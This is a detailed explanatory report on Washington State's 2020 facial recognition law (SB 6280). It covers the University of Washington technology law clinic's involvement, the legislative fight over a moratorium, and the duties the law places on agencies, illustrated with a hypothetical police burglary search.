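# The University of Washington Technology Law Clinic and Washington's 2020 Facial Recognition Law (SB 6280)

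## What is the University of Washington clinic, and what did it do about facial recognition?

Senate Bill 6280 (SB 6280) is a Washington State law on government use of facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Hunton's *Washington State Passes Law Restricting Use of Facial Recognition Services* (2020) explains that state and local agencies may use the software if they first file a notice of intent and produce a report on the system, its purpose and its data. Governor Jay Inslee signed the law on 31 March 2020, according to Inside Privacy's *Washington Enacts New Facial Recognition Law*, and it took effect on 1 July 2021. Catalyst's *Washington Passes Deficient Facial Recognition Bill* noted that no other US state had passed a law on government use of the technology.

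Two people from the University of Washington School of Law testified against the bill. One of them, Jevan Hutson, was then leading work on artificial intelligence (AI) at the school's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic. The clinic is a course in which law students research technology policy and draft laws. It does not list SB 6280 among the laws it helped shape.

### How facial recognition works

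A facial recognition system finds a face in an image and separates it from the rest of the scene. It then measures landmarks, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the cheekbones, and turns the measurements into a numerical code called a template or faceprint. Legislative staff described these steps and the two ways of using the template for lawmakers in the Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020).

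One-to-one matching checks whether two photos show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. One-to-many matching compares a photo of an unknown person with a database of known people, and police can use it to identify a suspect. Washington's Department of Licensing was already using matching software in 2020 to check whether an applicant for a driver's licence held one under another name.

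A facial recognition system can wrongly match two different people (a "false positive") or miss a match that exists (a "false negative"). A missed match may lock someone out of a phone or let a suspect go unidentified. A false match in a police search points officers towards an innocent person, and the risk grows with the size of the database. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, a search of one million faces would produce about ten wrong matches. With an error rate ten times higher, it would produce about a hundred. House staff added that systems perform better when the two images come from similar surroundings, so a check at a passport desk should be more accurate than a search using a blurred frame from a street camera.

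In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released a study of facial recognition programs. Government Technology reported that the programs misidentified people of colour more often than white people and women more often than men, and that they also did worse with children and the elderly. Representative Entenman, who wanted to pause use of the technology, said in Washington House Democrats' *Facial Recognition Moratorium* that many of the programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify people of colour, especially Black people. In the debate over SB 6280, people sometimes cited only the top of that range. For example, one opponent told a House committee that error rates for people of colour were 100 times higher.

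### The clinic and its methods

William Covington, a lecturer at the law school who had started out in telecommunications law, launched the clinic in 2003. He first funded it with a *cy pres* grant, money from a legal settlement that a court directs to a related cause. By 2019, the clinic was one of a handful of technology policy clinics in the country, according to *UW's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic* (2019), an article in the state bar association's magazine, NWLawyer.

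Covington found most projects by writing to the Legislature to ask which new technologies needed legal research. Others came through experts he knew in government, industry and the law. He chose students (about a dozen in one recent year) from the applicants for their mix of backgrounds and technical skill, and guided them through a year of work. Engineers, programmers, company representatives and legislators taught them the subject. Some projects ended in a finding, such as the conclusion that publicly owned fibre internet in King County would not pay for itself. Others ended in a proposed law. UW Law's *Information for Students* says that students working on a proposed law meet the groups with a stake in the matter, do legal and other research, and take a bill through several drafts with comments from some of those groups. For a project on Seattle's surveillance ordinance, the groups included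 police, manufacturers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

Deborah Eddy, a former state legislator who worked with the clinic in its early years, told NWLawyer that lobbyists still drove most policy discussions in the state capital. She thought the clinic slowly reduced their influence by giving legislators research from people with no financial interest in the outcome.

The clearest example of the clinic's influence came in 2016, when students drafted Executive Order 16-01, on how state agencies protect personal information. The Legislature built on the order in House Bill 2875, which became law the same year. UW Law's *About the Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic* also credits students with drafting the legislation behind the state's privacy office, now the Office of Privacy and Data Protection. The version of SB 6280 that a Senate committee approved in January 2020 would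 have had agencies send that office a yearly report on their use of facial recognition, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020).

### Testimony in 2019 and 2020

In early 2019, a year before SB 6280, Hutson spoke at a hearing on House Bill 1654, which would have required agencies to get a warrant before using facial recognition to monitor public footage and barred its use on police body-camera recordings. Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate* described the ACLU's bill that session as a ban that would last until the technology met set conditions. Hutson warned that face surveillance could "amplify existing biases" and harm communities that police had long watched more closely. Emma Scher, who reported on the hearing, identified him as president of the law school's Student Bar Association and did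 not mention the clinic.

His clinic role probably began some months later. His law firm's biography, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Jevan Hutson*, lists him as Lead AI Policy Advocate for 2019–2020. Clinic students work for a full school year, so that most likely means from autumn 2019 until he graduated in 2020. The same biography lists a 2019 internship with the technology project of the ACLU of Washington, which went on to oppose SB 6280. Best Lawyers' *Jevan Hutson* adds that he led the clinic's policy work on facial recognition and represented the university on a Port of Seattle advisory group on biometrics (the measurement of faces, fingerprints and other bodily features). Hutson presumably supplied the information for both biographies, but there is little reason to doubt their account of his clinic role, since the law school later put him in charge of the clinic.

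The Senate Committee on Environment, Energy and Technology heard SB 6280 on 15 January 2020. Senator Joe Nguyen, the sponsor, and Ryan Harkins of Microsoft spoke for it. Five people spoke against it: Hutson, Cameron Cantrell, Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington, James McMahan of the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs, and Mark Streuli of Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police. Senate staff listed both Hutson and Cantrell under the law school. Cantrell may have been a clinic student too, but their listing does not confirm this or show whether either of them spoke for the clinic or only for themselves.

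Staff also merged the opponents' arguments into one summary without saying who made which. Some opponents asked for a moratorium on government use until agencies met certain requirements. They objected that the bill would regulate the technology before communities had decided whether they wanted it. The summary also includes concerns about the search warrant provisions and a complaint that the reporting duties would deter agencies from using some technology. That complaint sounds more like the police association or Motorola than the ACLU. Hutson was almost certainly among those who wanted a moratorium, given his internship and what he wrote soon afterwards.

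Hutson's writing is the best guide to his reasoning. He and Luke Stark, a media scholar at Western University in Canada, wrote a law review article, *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022), against what they called physiognomic AI, software that infers a person's character, abilities or future from their body or behaviour. They argued that safeguards such as notice, consent and human review do not answer the objection, because they treat an unjust practice as a badly run one. They asked readers to imagine officials who grade people's worth by measuring their skulls, a practice that would still be unacceptable if a supervisor checked the measurements. On this view, a legislature that debates how to use such a system has already conceded that it should be used. This is close to the complaint about communities that Senate staff had recorded in 2020.

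The argument also bears directly on SB 6280, since one of the bill's main safeguards was meaningful human review, a check by trained people who can change the outcome. But the skull comparison fits some uses of facial recognition better than others. Testers can measure how often software misjudges whether two photos show the same person, because that question has a right answer, unlike the question of whether a face reveals a dishonest character. Stark and Hutson still counted facial recognition as a type of physiognomic AI, though they conceded in a footnote that most physiognomic AI does not aim to identify anyone. They also cited the legal scholar Lindsey Barrett, who favours a ban on facial recognition but considers procedural rules better than none.

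No one from the law school appears on the list of speakers when SB 6280 reached a House committee in late February.

### The bill against AI profiling

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2644* (2020) had its first reading in the House on 16 January 2020, the day after the Senate hearing. It dealt with the kind of inference that Stark and Hutson later attacked. The bill defined "artificial intelligence-enabled profiling" as an automated or partly automated process that analyses a person's external or internal characteristics to judge their state of mind, character, political affiliation, religious beliefs, immigration status or employability, among other things. In GeekWire's example, a shop's security camera scans a customer's expression and alerts the clerk that the customer looks fearful and angry, and the owner, worried about shoplifting, throws the customer out.

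SB 6280 would not touch that case. It applies only to government agencies, and slides from Washington State (2023) define a facial recognition service by three uses: identifying people, verifying who they are, and tracking them persistently. A camera that guesses at moods does none of these. HB 2644 would have covered businesses, individuals and public bodies alike, and it relied on prohibition where SB 6280 relied on procedure:

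| | HB 2644 | SB 6280, as the Senate committee approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Software that infers traits or states of mind | Software that identifies, verifies or tracks people |
| Who must comply | Businesses, individuals and public bodies | State and local agencies |
| Decisions on housing, jobs, health care and similar matters | No profiling at all | Facial recognition allowed, with meaningful human review |
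| Public places | No profiling equipment in shops, parks, schools and the like | Ongoing surveillance only to investigate serious crime, with a warrant or in an emergency |

HB 2644 would have let anyone harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 if the violation was negligent and at least $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 2644* (2020) lists a committee hearing for 28 January. Two of the bill's five sponsors held senior posts on that committee, Representative Smith as ranking minority member and Representative Kloba as vice chair. The bill did not become law.

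Clinic students may have drafted the bill, but the evidence is not strong enough to credit the clinic. The timing and subject make it plausible, and the clinic trains students to draft bills. Hutson was leading its AI policy work that winter, and his later article quotes the bill at length as a model for other legislatures. But the bill's text names only the five legislators, and Stark and Hutson do not say who wrote it, although a co-author who had helped draft it would have had good reason to disclose that.

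The clinic's own list of achievements doesn't include SB 6280 or HB 2644 either. UW Law lists the privacy office, House Bill 1788 on the sharing of intimate images without consent, House Bill 2970 on self-driving vehicles, and changes to Seattle's surveillance ordinance. It credits students with helping to pass HB 1788, although according to NWLawyer that bill stalled in committee and a similar one replaced it. Since UW Law counted HB 1788, it would probably have counted SB 6280 if the clinic's students had written any of it.

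Proposals to ban profiling continued after the bill died. In 2021 GeekWire reported on a proposal to regulate automated decisions by government, which included a ban on agencies' use of AI profiling in public spaces. According to The Nexus, Kloba later sponsored the People's Privacy Act, a bill created by the ACLU of Washington that would have banned profiling equipment and facial recognition in places open to the public.

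### The clinic under Hutson

After graduating, Hutson practised privacy law and spent time in the legal departments of Meta and Microsoft, SB 6280's main corporate supporter. He returned to the law school to teach, and UW Law's *Legal Issues with AI* identified him as the clinic's director in 2024.

That year the Legislature created a state AI Task Force through a bill from Senator Nguyen, who also sponsored SB 6280, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced. Its members included Harkins of Microsoft and Tee Sannon of the ACLU of Washington, according to the Washington State AI Task Force (2024). The Attorney General's Office asked the clinic for background research, which eight students did under Hutson's supervision. They summarised civil rights laws and how governments enforce them, built a spreadsheet of other states' AI bills, and studied rules abroad. Some collected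 cases of harm, including wrongful arrests that resulted from faulty facial recognition. The office thanked the clinic in the report for its "invaluable research assistance", according to UW Law. The students provided research and policy analysis, and the task force made the recommendations.

Two of the clinic's other projects for 2024–2025 revisited issues from 2020. In one, students set out to compare how Washington, Texas and Illinois enforce their biometric privacy laws and to recommend changes. In the other, they planned to send public records requests to police agencies across Washington about emotion recognition, software that is supposed to detect feelings from faces or voices. SB 6280 does not cover this software if it does not also identify or track anyone, so the law would not require agencies to report it. A third project used records requests to examine how the state prison system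 monitors social media.

UW Law described all of these as planned work, with public reports to follow, and its list of projects ends at 2024–2025. UW Law's *Jevan Hutson* shows Hutson still running the clinic and giving talks on AI and privacy as late as March 2026, but lists no clinic projects for that year.

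## Why did Washington pass SB 6280 instead of a moratorium?

Legislators proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and again in 2020, but neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on one. SB 6280 got further because it let agencies keep using the technology under rules, an approach that Microsoft supported and most senators accepted. In March 2020 the House passed a much stricter version. The Senate rejected it, and the two chambers agreed on a milder text on the last day of the session.

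### The 2019 bills

In January 2019 three senators, one of them Nguyen, introduced a moratorium bill, and Representative Cindy Ryu introduced its House counterpart, HB 1654. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019) would have stopped state and local agencies from obtaining or using facial recognition until:

- the attorney general certified that independent tests of the five systems with the largest market share had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age;
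- a task force of 15 people from communities with a history of being under surveillance reported on the risks to civil rights; and
- the Legislature passed a law that confirmed these steps and set limits on use.

The ban had no end date, so it would have lasted until the Legislature acted. The accuracy standard was also hard to meet. A test with millions of photos can detect very small differences between groups, so a system could have failed over a gap too small to matter in practice.

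Hutson, two other University of Washington speakers and the ACLU of Washington supported HB 1654 at its first hearing, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019). The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs opposed it. The Department of Licensing warned that it would need an exemption, because federal rules required facial recognition for the enhanced driver's licences it issued. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft registered as neutral, but staff recorded an objection from the neutral speakers that the bill would block good uses, such as reuniting missing children with their families. The objection was almost certainly Microsoft's, because the only other neutral speaker came from the Department of Licensing.

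Two House committees then removed the moratorium. The technology committee replaced it with a duty to follow the state's existing law on biometric data, which did not cover information derived from photographs. The Appropriations Committee cut the bill down to a single rule barring police from relying on a facial recognition match alone to establish probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest or a search. Ryu, who sat on that committee, declined to recommend her own bill in that form. The bill stalled in the House Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor, and the Senate bill never left its first committee, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1654* (2019) and *WA SB5528* (2019).

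Senator Reuven Carlyle rejected the idea behind both bills. "They want the default to be that you cannot use this technology," he said, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. His own bill, the Washington Privacy Act, mainly limited what companies could do with personal data. It also barred agencies from using facial recognition for surveillance in public places, except by police with a warrant or in an emergency, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Senate passes privacy bill limiting use of facial recognition technology* (2019).

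Microsoft had helped draft the privacy bill, according to WIRED's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* (2020). The company turned against the House version after members added a requirement that companies certify, before deploying facial recognition, that it worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. The two chambers could not reconcile their versions, and the bill died.

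The moratorium bills and the House's privacy bill had all made equal accuracy a condition of use. SB 6280 instead let agencies use the software as long as the vendor allowed independent tests and made a plan to fix any unfair differences they revealed. According to the Washington State House of Representatives, opponents told a House committee in 2020 that testing a system already in use amounted to experimenting on the public, and that marginalised communities would suffer most from it.

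### The choice in 2020

In 2020 senators split facial recognition rules between two bills, a new Washington Privacy Act for companies and SB 6280 for government agencies. GeekWire reported that the sponsors hoped this would double their chances of passing some rules.

House members offered two alternatives to SB 6280. Representative Zack Hudgins's *House Bill 2761* (2020) would have let local councils decide on police use of facial recognition, and Representative Debra Entenman's *House Bill 2856* (2020) would have imposed a new moratorium. The table compares both bills with the version of SB 6280 described in *Senate Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020).

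| | SB 6280, as the Senate passed it | HB 2856, as introduced | HB 2761, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Agencies may use facial recognition if they publish reports and follow set rules | No use | No police use without approval from the city or county council |
| Who must comply | State and local agencies | State and local agencies, and anyone running a place open to the public, such as a shop | Police and other law enforcement agencies |
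| Duration | Permanent | Until 1 July 2023 | Permanent |
| Exemptions | Systems that federal rules require | Driver's licence checks by the Department of Licensing | None |
| Enforcement | No right to sue | Lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation; the attorney general could also act against businesses | Regular compliance reviews, set up by the council |

Unlike the 2019 proposal, Entenman's ban would also have covered private businesses, but it would have ended on a fixed date even if the Legislature had not agreed on rules by then. Her bill would also have created a 24-member task force, with fifteen members from groups representing consumers or communities with a history of being surveilled, two from companies and one from the police. Its report would have been due by 30 September 2021, leaving legislators two regular sessions to act before the ban expired.

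HB 2761 would have let a city's elected council refuse facial recognition, but only for police use. The bill would not have required police to report their use to the state, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *House and Senate consider differing facial recognition bills* (2020).

### The case for rules

Nguyen wanted to prevent harmful uses of facial recognition, such as tracking protesters, and keep helpful ones, such as finding a kidnapper, but a moratorium would have stopped both. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for regulation in 2018, and WIRED found that the facial recognition rules in the two Senate bills mostly matched the suggestions Microsoft published that year. Microsoft kept selling the technology through its cloud business, while Google said it would not launch a similar service until appropriate safeguards existed.

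GeekWire reported that sceptics of Microsoft's support thought the company and Amazon had taken part in the process to keep the rules from becoming too burdensome for business.

Nguyen's job as a program manager at Microsoft added to the criticism. Washington's legislators serve part-time, and some hold other full-time jobs. He told WIRED that he would love not to have to work there, but he had three children and a mortgage. He said the bill came from his concern about misuse of the technology and had nothing to do with his job. "I'm putting more regulation and oversight over the tech industry," he said. After the bill became law, OneZero published *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington's Facial Recognition Law*, and Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* made a similar charge.

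Those accounts leave out that Nguyen had nine co-sponsors, that he had put his name to a moratorium the year before, and that other legislators changed his text before it passed. But the law suited Microsoft. It left companies free to sell facial recognition to police, and the testing rule was probably less of a burden for Microsoft than for smaller firms. One industry objection at a House hearing was that opening software to outside testers would disadvantage small developers, who made it only for government and did not offer it publicly. Microsoft already sold access to its system over the internet.

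### The case for a pause

The ACLU of Washington argued that people should decide whether government used facial recognition before legislators decided how. At the Senate hearing in January, its project manager, Jennifer Lee, said Nguyen's bill ignored the interests of marginalised communities. Nguyen answered that he had met plenty of their representatives. Lee replied that respecting these communities meant pausing the technology until people could say whether they wanted it.

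On 14 February 2020 the ACLU and 22 other organisations wrote to House members asking them to pass HB 2856. The signatories included civil rights groups, public defenders and Densho, which had also written to legislators separately to oppose SB 6280. They wrote that at least 26 agencies in the state had used facial recognition, mostly without public debate (ACLU of Washington, 2020). The figure came from an October 2019 public records request. The groups also pointed to earlier surveillance of Japanese Americans and Muslims as a reason to expect abuse.

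The coalition objected that SB 6280 restricted only "ongoing" surveillance, meaning following a particular person over time, so police could still scan a crowd at a place of worship or a large event. The coalition also said that better accuracy would not justify wider use. According to the Washington State House of Representatives' summary of its February hearing on SB 6280, opponents argued that widespread surveillance would threaten people's rights even if the software worked perfectly. This is a stronger argument for a pause than bias alone, because companies can reduce bias by improving their software. But it is somewhat at odds with the ACLU's support for the 2019 bills, which tied the end of the moratorium partly to accuracy tests. The coalition still wanted conditions like those added to HB 2856, and it wanted the exemption for driver's licences removed.

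Both approaches had drawbacks, and the two sides disagreed about who should bear them. HB 2856 would have deprived police for three years of a tool they said helped solve serious crimes, whereas SB 6280 would have left people at risk of false matches and surveillance while legislators learned whether the rules worked. One opponent at the House hearing compared facial recognition to plutonium, which has a few good uses but is otherwise very dangerous.

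### Objections from police and industry

Police groups opposed SB 6280 for the opposite reason. The sheriffs and police chiefs said a warrant for public surveillance was unnecessary because no one has an expectation of privacy in public. Motorola also found the warrant requirement too onerous. Axon, which makes police body cameras, feared that outside testing could expose trade secrets or private data. The Association of Washington Cities called the reporting requirements onerous in *Changes to facial recognition fails to bring relief for local government* (2020).

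Motorola, Axon, the police association and the Association of Washington Business liked the moratorium bill, HB 2856, even less than SB 6280, and all testified against it. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020), opponents said that officers treated a match as a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that a ban would stop legitimate uses. They also wanted police to be able to use the software to blur the faces of children and crime victims in video before releasing it. The committee added an exemption for this use.

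### Why the moratorium stalled

On 4 February, nine members of the House technology committee, including its senior Republicans, recommended HB 2856, and the committee report records no dissent. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2020) shows that the bill went to the Rules Committee two days later and stopped there, without reaching the House floor.

No legislator appears to have explained why the legislature chose SB 6280 over a moratorium. The most likely reason is that a moratorium had little chance in the Senate, which had let the 2019 moratorium bill die in committee. Senators passed SB 6280 by 30 votes to 18 on 19 February, and a few weeks later they rejected limits far milder than a ban. Once SB 6280 reached the House, members who wanted tighter rules could also add them to a bill the Senate had already passed, as Entenman herself did.

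### The House rewrite

On 6 March the House adopted Entenman's amendment, which replaced the whole text of the bill. The Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280* (2020) contains five major changes:

- **Warrants:** Agencies needed one for any surveillance, including a single search to identify someone. The exceptions were emergencies, missing children and identifying the dead.
- **Local approval:** An agency needed approval from its council or governing board before it could start an accountability report. The same body then had to adopt the finished report before the agency could use the system.
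- **Existing systems:** Agencies already using facial recognition had to stop until they complied.
- **Right to sue:** People could ask a court to order an agency to follow the law and could recover their legal costs if they won. They could not claim damages from the agency.
- **Businesses:** Companies needed consent before adding a customer's face to a system in premises open to the public. They faced damages of at least $7,500 per violation.

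The amendment took local approval from HB 2761 and imposed a temporary halt on agencies that already used the technology. The House passed the amended bill 63–33, with 54 Democrats and 9 Republicans in favour and 2 Democrats and 31 Republicans against (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2020). Senate staff reported the vote as 41–56, but that must be an error, since that result would have defeated the bill.

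The Senate refused the changes the next day. The private right of action had also alarmed local governments. The Association of Washington Cities' *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020) urged cities to ask their legislators immediately to remove it.

### The final compromise

The House stood by its version, so on 10 March each chamber named three members to a conference committee to negotiate a single text. They included Nguyen from the Senate and Entenman and Hudgins from the House, according to LegiScan's *WA SB6280* (2020).

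The negotiators' first report dropped much of what the House had won. The Washington State Legislature's text of that report contains no right to sue and no requirement for local approval, and it allowed agencies with existing contracts to wait until renewal before producing an accountability report. But the negotiators kept the rules for businesses and a broad warrant requirement that covered even a single identification.

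The Senate did not adopt the report. Senators probably objected to the business rules, the broad warrant requirement, or both, since the final law left them out. The right to sue cannot have been the reason, because the negotiators had already dropped it.

The same six legislators produced a second report on 12 March, the last day of the session. The House passed it that day by 53 votes to 43 and the Senate by 27 to 21. Both majorities were smaller than when each chamber had passed its own version.

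Entenman called the agreement "a sensible compromise" in Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. She was confident that the bill provided adequate guardrails because it required community input and a check of any government use for accuracy, necessity and fairness. Time pressure probably also influenced her decision to support it. If the House had rejected the deal that evening, legislators would have had to start again in the next session, after two years of work that had produced no state law.

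Her reasons did not address the ACLU's main objection. She welcomed community input on how agencies used facial recognition, while the ACLU wanted communities to decide whether agencies used it. But the compromise included a task force, which could have kept that question open. Hudgins said the bill wasn't perfect and that he looked forward to working with the task force on necessary improvements.

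### The governor's partial veto

Governor Inslee signed the bill on 31 March 2020 but used a partial veto to remove the task force. He said he did this because the Legislature had not funded it in the budget.

GeekWire's *Microsoft president calls Washington state's new facial recognition law significant breakthrough* reported that Brad Smith called the law "a significant breakthrough" and praised its balance. Lee was "extremely disappointed", particularly by the loss of the task force, and promised to keep pushing for a moratorium, according to the ACLU of Washington's *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*. In a longer response, the ACLU of Washington said the veto had removed "any semblance of community oversight". That went too far, since agencies still had to consult the public before using a system, though they did not need the public's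 agreement.

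## What must an agency do before and while it uses facial recognition?

Before an agency uses facial recognition, it must notify its governing body, publish a detailed report, consult the public and wait 90 days, but it does not need anyone's approval for the system. While using the system, the agency must train its staff, keep records and have people review important decisions. It can follow someone through public places or identify people on live video only with a warrant or court order, or in an emergency.

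These rules come from the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), the text that Governor Inslee signed. The codified version, *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, showed no amendments in September 2023. In 2026 legislators considered *Substitute Senate Bill 5956*, which would have stopped school districts from tracking students with facial recognition or identifying them in real time, even with a warrant. The bill passed the Senate but died in March, according to BillTrack50's *WA SB5956* (2026). The bill's text reprinted the section on surveillance and police use and cited only the 2020 law as its history, so that section was still in its original form in January 2026.

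In a hypothetical case, a city police department that has never used facial recognition has a still image of a burglar from a shop's security camera. It wants to compare the image with 100,000 booking photos, which police take of people they arrest. Later, it wants to look for the suspect on a live street camera.

### Notice of intent

The department first files a notice of intent with the city council and states what it wants the technology for. A county agency files with the county council, a port district with its port commission, and a state agency with the Technology Services Board, which oversees the state government's information technology. The statute calls these bodies "legislative authorities".

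The council does not have to approve the notice. The House had wanted to require approval, and the final text may include wording left over from that version. It lets an agency begin its report "once it files the notice of intent by the legislative authority", which would make more sense if the phrase had originally referred to approval by the authority.

### The accountability report

The department must then write an accountability report before it develops, buys or uses the system. In clear and understandable terms, the report must cover at least:

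- the system's name, vendor and version, and what it can and cannot do;
- the data it takes in, where the data comes from, and what new data the system is likely to produce;
- the purpose, the decisions the system will make or support, and the expected benefits, with any research that demonstrates them;
- a policy on who may use the system and when, how long the agency keeps data, how it protects and shares the data, and how it trains staff;
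- how the agency will test the system;
- the rate of false matches, possible effects on protected groups, and how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%;
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights, including unequal effects on marginalised communities, and specific steps to reduce them; and
- how people can give feedback and how the agency will respond.

The report must describe what the system can do, including foreseeable abilities beyond the planned use. If detectives plan to search only still images but the chosen product can also search live video, the department must report that ability. The department must also require vendors to disclose any complaints or reports of bias. Because the report must name the vendor and version, the department has to choose a product before it is allowed to buy it.

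### Public consultation and the 90-day wait

Before finalising the report, the department must invite public comments, hold at least three community meetings and consider the issues people raise. The statute sets no minimum length for the comment period, and the department does not have to change its plans in response.

The department then posts the final report on its website, communicates it clearly to the public and submits it to the council, which must also post it. The department must then wait at least 90 days before putting the system into operational use. If it publishes the report on 1 March, detectives can run their first search on 30 May. The statute makes no exception to this wait for urgent cases. In an emergency an agency may not need a warrant, but it still needs the report.

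State agencies email their notices and reports to the state's technology agency, WaTech. WaTech's *Facial Recognition* says the Technology Services Board must post both, although the statute mentions posting only for the reports.

### Updates and annual reports

The department must update its report every two years. Before using the system for a purpose the report does not cover, it must consult the public again and adopt an updated report. It is less clear whether a routine two-year update needs fresh consultation. *Facial Recognition* (2023), a slide presentation for agencies by Washington's state privacy office, mentions public comment for new uses but not for routine updates.

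The law requires annual reports only on surveillance warrants, not on an agency's general use of facial recognition. Each January, an agency that has applied for a warrant must give its legislative authority a summary of the gender, race or ethnicity, age and location of the people named in its applications, without identifying them. An agency that only searches still images will normally have nothing to report.

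All agencies must keep sufficient records of their use of facial recognition to allow public reporting and an audit of whether they followed their own policies.

### Meaningful human review

An agency must ensure meaningful human review when it uses facial recognition to make "decisions that produce legal effects" or similarly significant effects. The statute defines these as decisions that result in the provision or denial of:

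- financial and lending services, housing or insurance;
- education enrolment or employment opportunities;
- health care or basic necessities such as food and water; or
- criminal justice.

Decisions that affect a person's civil rights also count.

The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), a staff summary, leaves criminal justice off the list, but the enacted text includes it. The wording is awkward because police do not provide or deny criminal justice the way a housing authority provides or denies housing. MRSC's *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a guide for local governments, interprets the term as "criminal justice findings". An arrest almost certainly counts, since it also affects civil rights. It is less clear whether the list covers a detective's decision to interview someone because their booking photo appeared in the results.

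Under the statute, a decision gets meaningful human review if at least one trained person with the power to change it checks or supervises it. In the burglary case, a trained sergeant who could call off an arrest would qualify. The detective who ran the search might also qualify, because the definition does not require a second person or anyone from outside the department. Reviewers do not have to compare the photos themselves or write down their reasons.

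### Testing by the agency

If the system will contribute to decisions with legal effects, the department must test it in operational conditions before deploying it. For the burglary search, a sensible test would use the kind of images detectives have, such as blurred frames from shop cameras, not just clear portraits. The department must also follow all the developer's guidance on getting good results. The statute sets no pass mark, so the department decides whether the system performs well enough.

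### Independent testing

The department must require its vendor to open the system to independent testers. The vendor can do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or another technical means of its choice. A tester could send thousands of photos of people whose identities are known, count the errors, and compare the results by race, skin tone, gender, age or disability.

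If a test shows "material unfair performance differences" between groups, the vendor must develop and carry out a plan to reduce them within 90 days of receiving the results. The tester must share its methods and data so that the vendor can reproduce the test in full. The vendor doesn't have to disclose proprietary data or provide access in a way that increases the risk of cyberattacks.

These rules make testing possible but do not require it. The statute does not define "material" or "unfair", and the department may keep using the system while the vendor works on a problem.

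### What the error rates mean for a search

Suppose a tester finds that the department's system makes one false match in every 10,000 comparisons, and ten times as many for one group. A search of the 100,000 booking photos would then produce about 10 false matches for most suspects and about 100 for a suspect from that group. If the burglar had never been arrested, every match would be false. (These figures are invented, and real rates depend on the software, the photos and how similar two faces must be to count as a match.)

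A tenfold gap would probably count as a material unfair difference, and the vendor would then have to act, perhaps by retraining the software on more varied photos.

The same figures expose a problem with the 1% threshold in the accountability report. The statute does not specify whether to count errors per comparison or per search:

| | Most people | Group with the higher error rate |
|---|---|---|
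| False matches per comparison | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected false matches in a search of 100,000 photos | 10 | 100 |
| Searches with at least one false match | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Both rates are far below 1% when measured per comparison, so the clause would not require the department to explain how it will address them. A system would have to produce about 1,000 false matches in a single search to reach the threshold. If the rate is measured per search, it is far above 1% for everyone, because nearly every search includes at least one error. The department could still use the system if its report explained how it would deal with the errors.

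### Training

The agency must periodically train everyone who operates the system or processes personal data from it. The training must cover what the system can and cannot do, how to interpret and act on its results, and, where it applies, the duty of meaningful human review. The statute does not specify a number of hours, set a schedule or require an exam.

### Searching the burglary photo

Once the department has completed these steps, detectives can run the burglary photo through the system without a warrant. The warrant rule covers "ongoing surveillance", persistent tracking, and identification in real time or near real time. A single search with an image from last week's burglary is none of these. But the statute does not define "near real time", so a search a few minutes after the camera recorded the burglar might need a warrant.

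Detectives would also need a warrant if they used the software to trace the suspect's movements through stored recordings from street cameras, because the statute's definition of ongoing surveillance includes using historical records to track someone through public places.

Several other rules apply to the search and what follows it:

- **Probable cause:** The match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. Detectives need other evidence, such as a fingerprint or stolen goods, though they can combine it with the match.
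- **Images:** Detectives cannot use the system to identify someone from a sketch or other manually produced image. They also cannot substantively manipulate a photo in a way that is inconsistent with the vendor's intended use and training. Brightening a dark image might be acceptable, but pasting in another person's eyes almost certainly would not be.
- **Protected characteristics:** An agency cannot apply facial recognition to someone because of their race, ethnicity, religion, political views, immigration status, age, disability, gender, sexual orientation or another protected characteristic. The ban has no exception for a suspect's description, so narrowing the booking photos to people of one race could be unlawful even if a witness had described the burglar that way.
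- **Disclosure:** If prosecutors charge someone, the agency must disclose its use of facial recognition on that defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial".

The disclosure rule does not specify what information the defendant should receive. A defence lawyer would probably want to know how many other people the system matched, but the rule does not expressly require the department to reveal this. Its only deadline is the trial, so a defendant who pleads guilty early may never learn about the search. People whom police investigate but never charge have no right under this law to be told.

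### Scanning the live street camera

If the department's original accountability report covered only still images, a live search is a new purpose, so the department must consult the public again and update the report. It may also have to wait another 90 days, although the statute is less clear about this.

The department then needs one of three grounds for each use:

- a warrant that authorises it;
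- exigent circumstances, which generally means an emergency that leaves no time to get a warrant; or
- a court order, but only to find or identify a missing person or to identify someone who has died.

A judge can issue the court order after hearing only from the police, if an officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant and the judge agrees. For the burglary suspect, the department would need a warrant unless there was an emergency. The Senate committee's version limited surveillance to serious crimes, but the enacted text does not.

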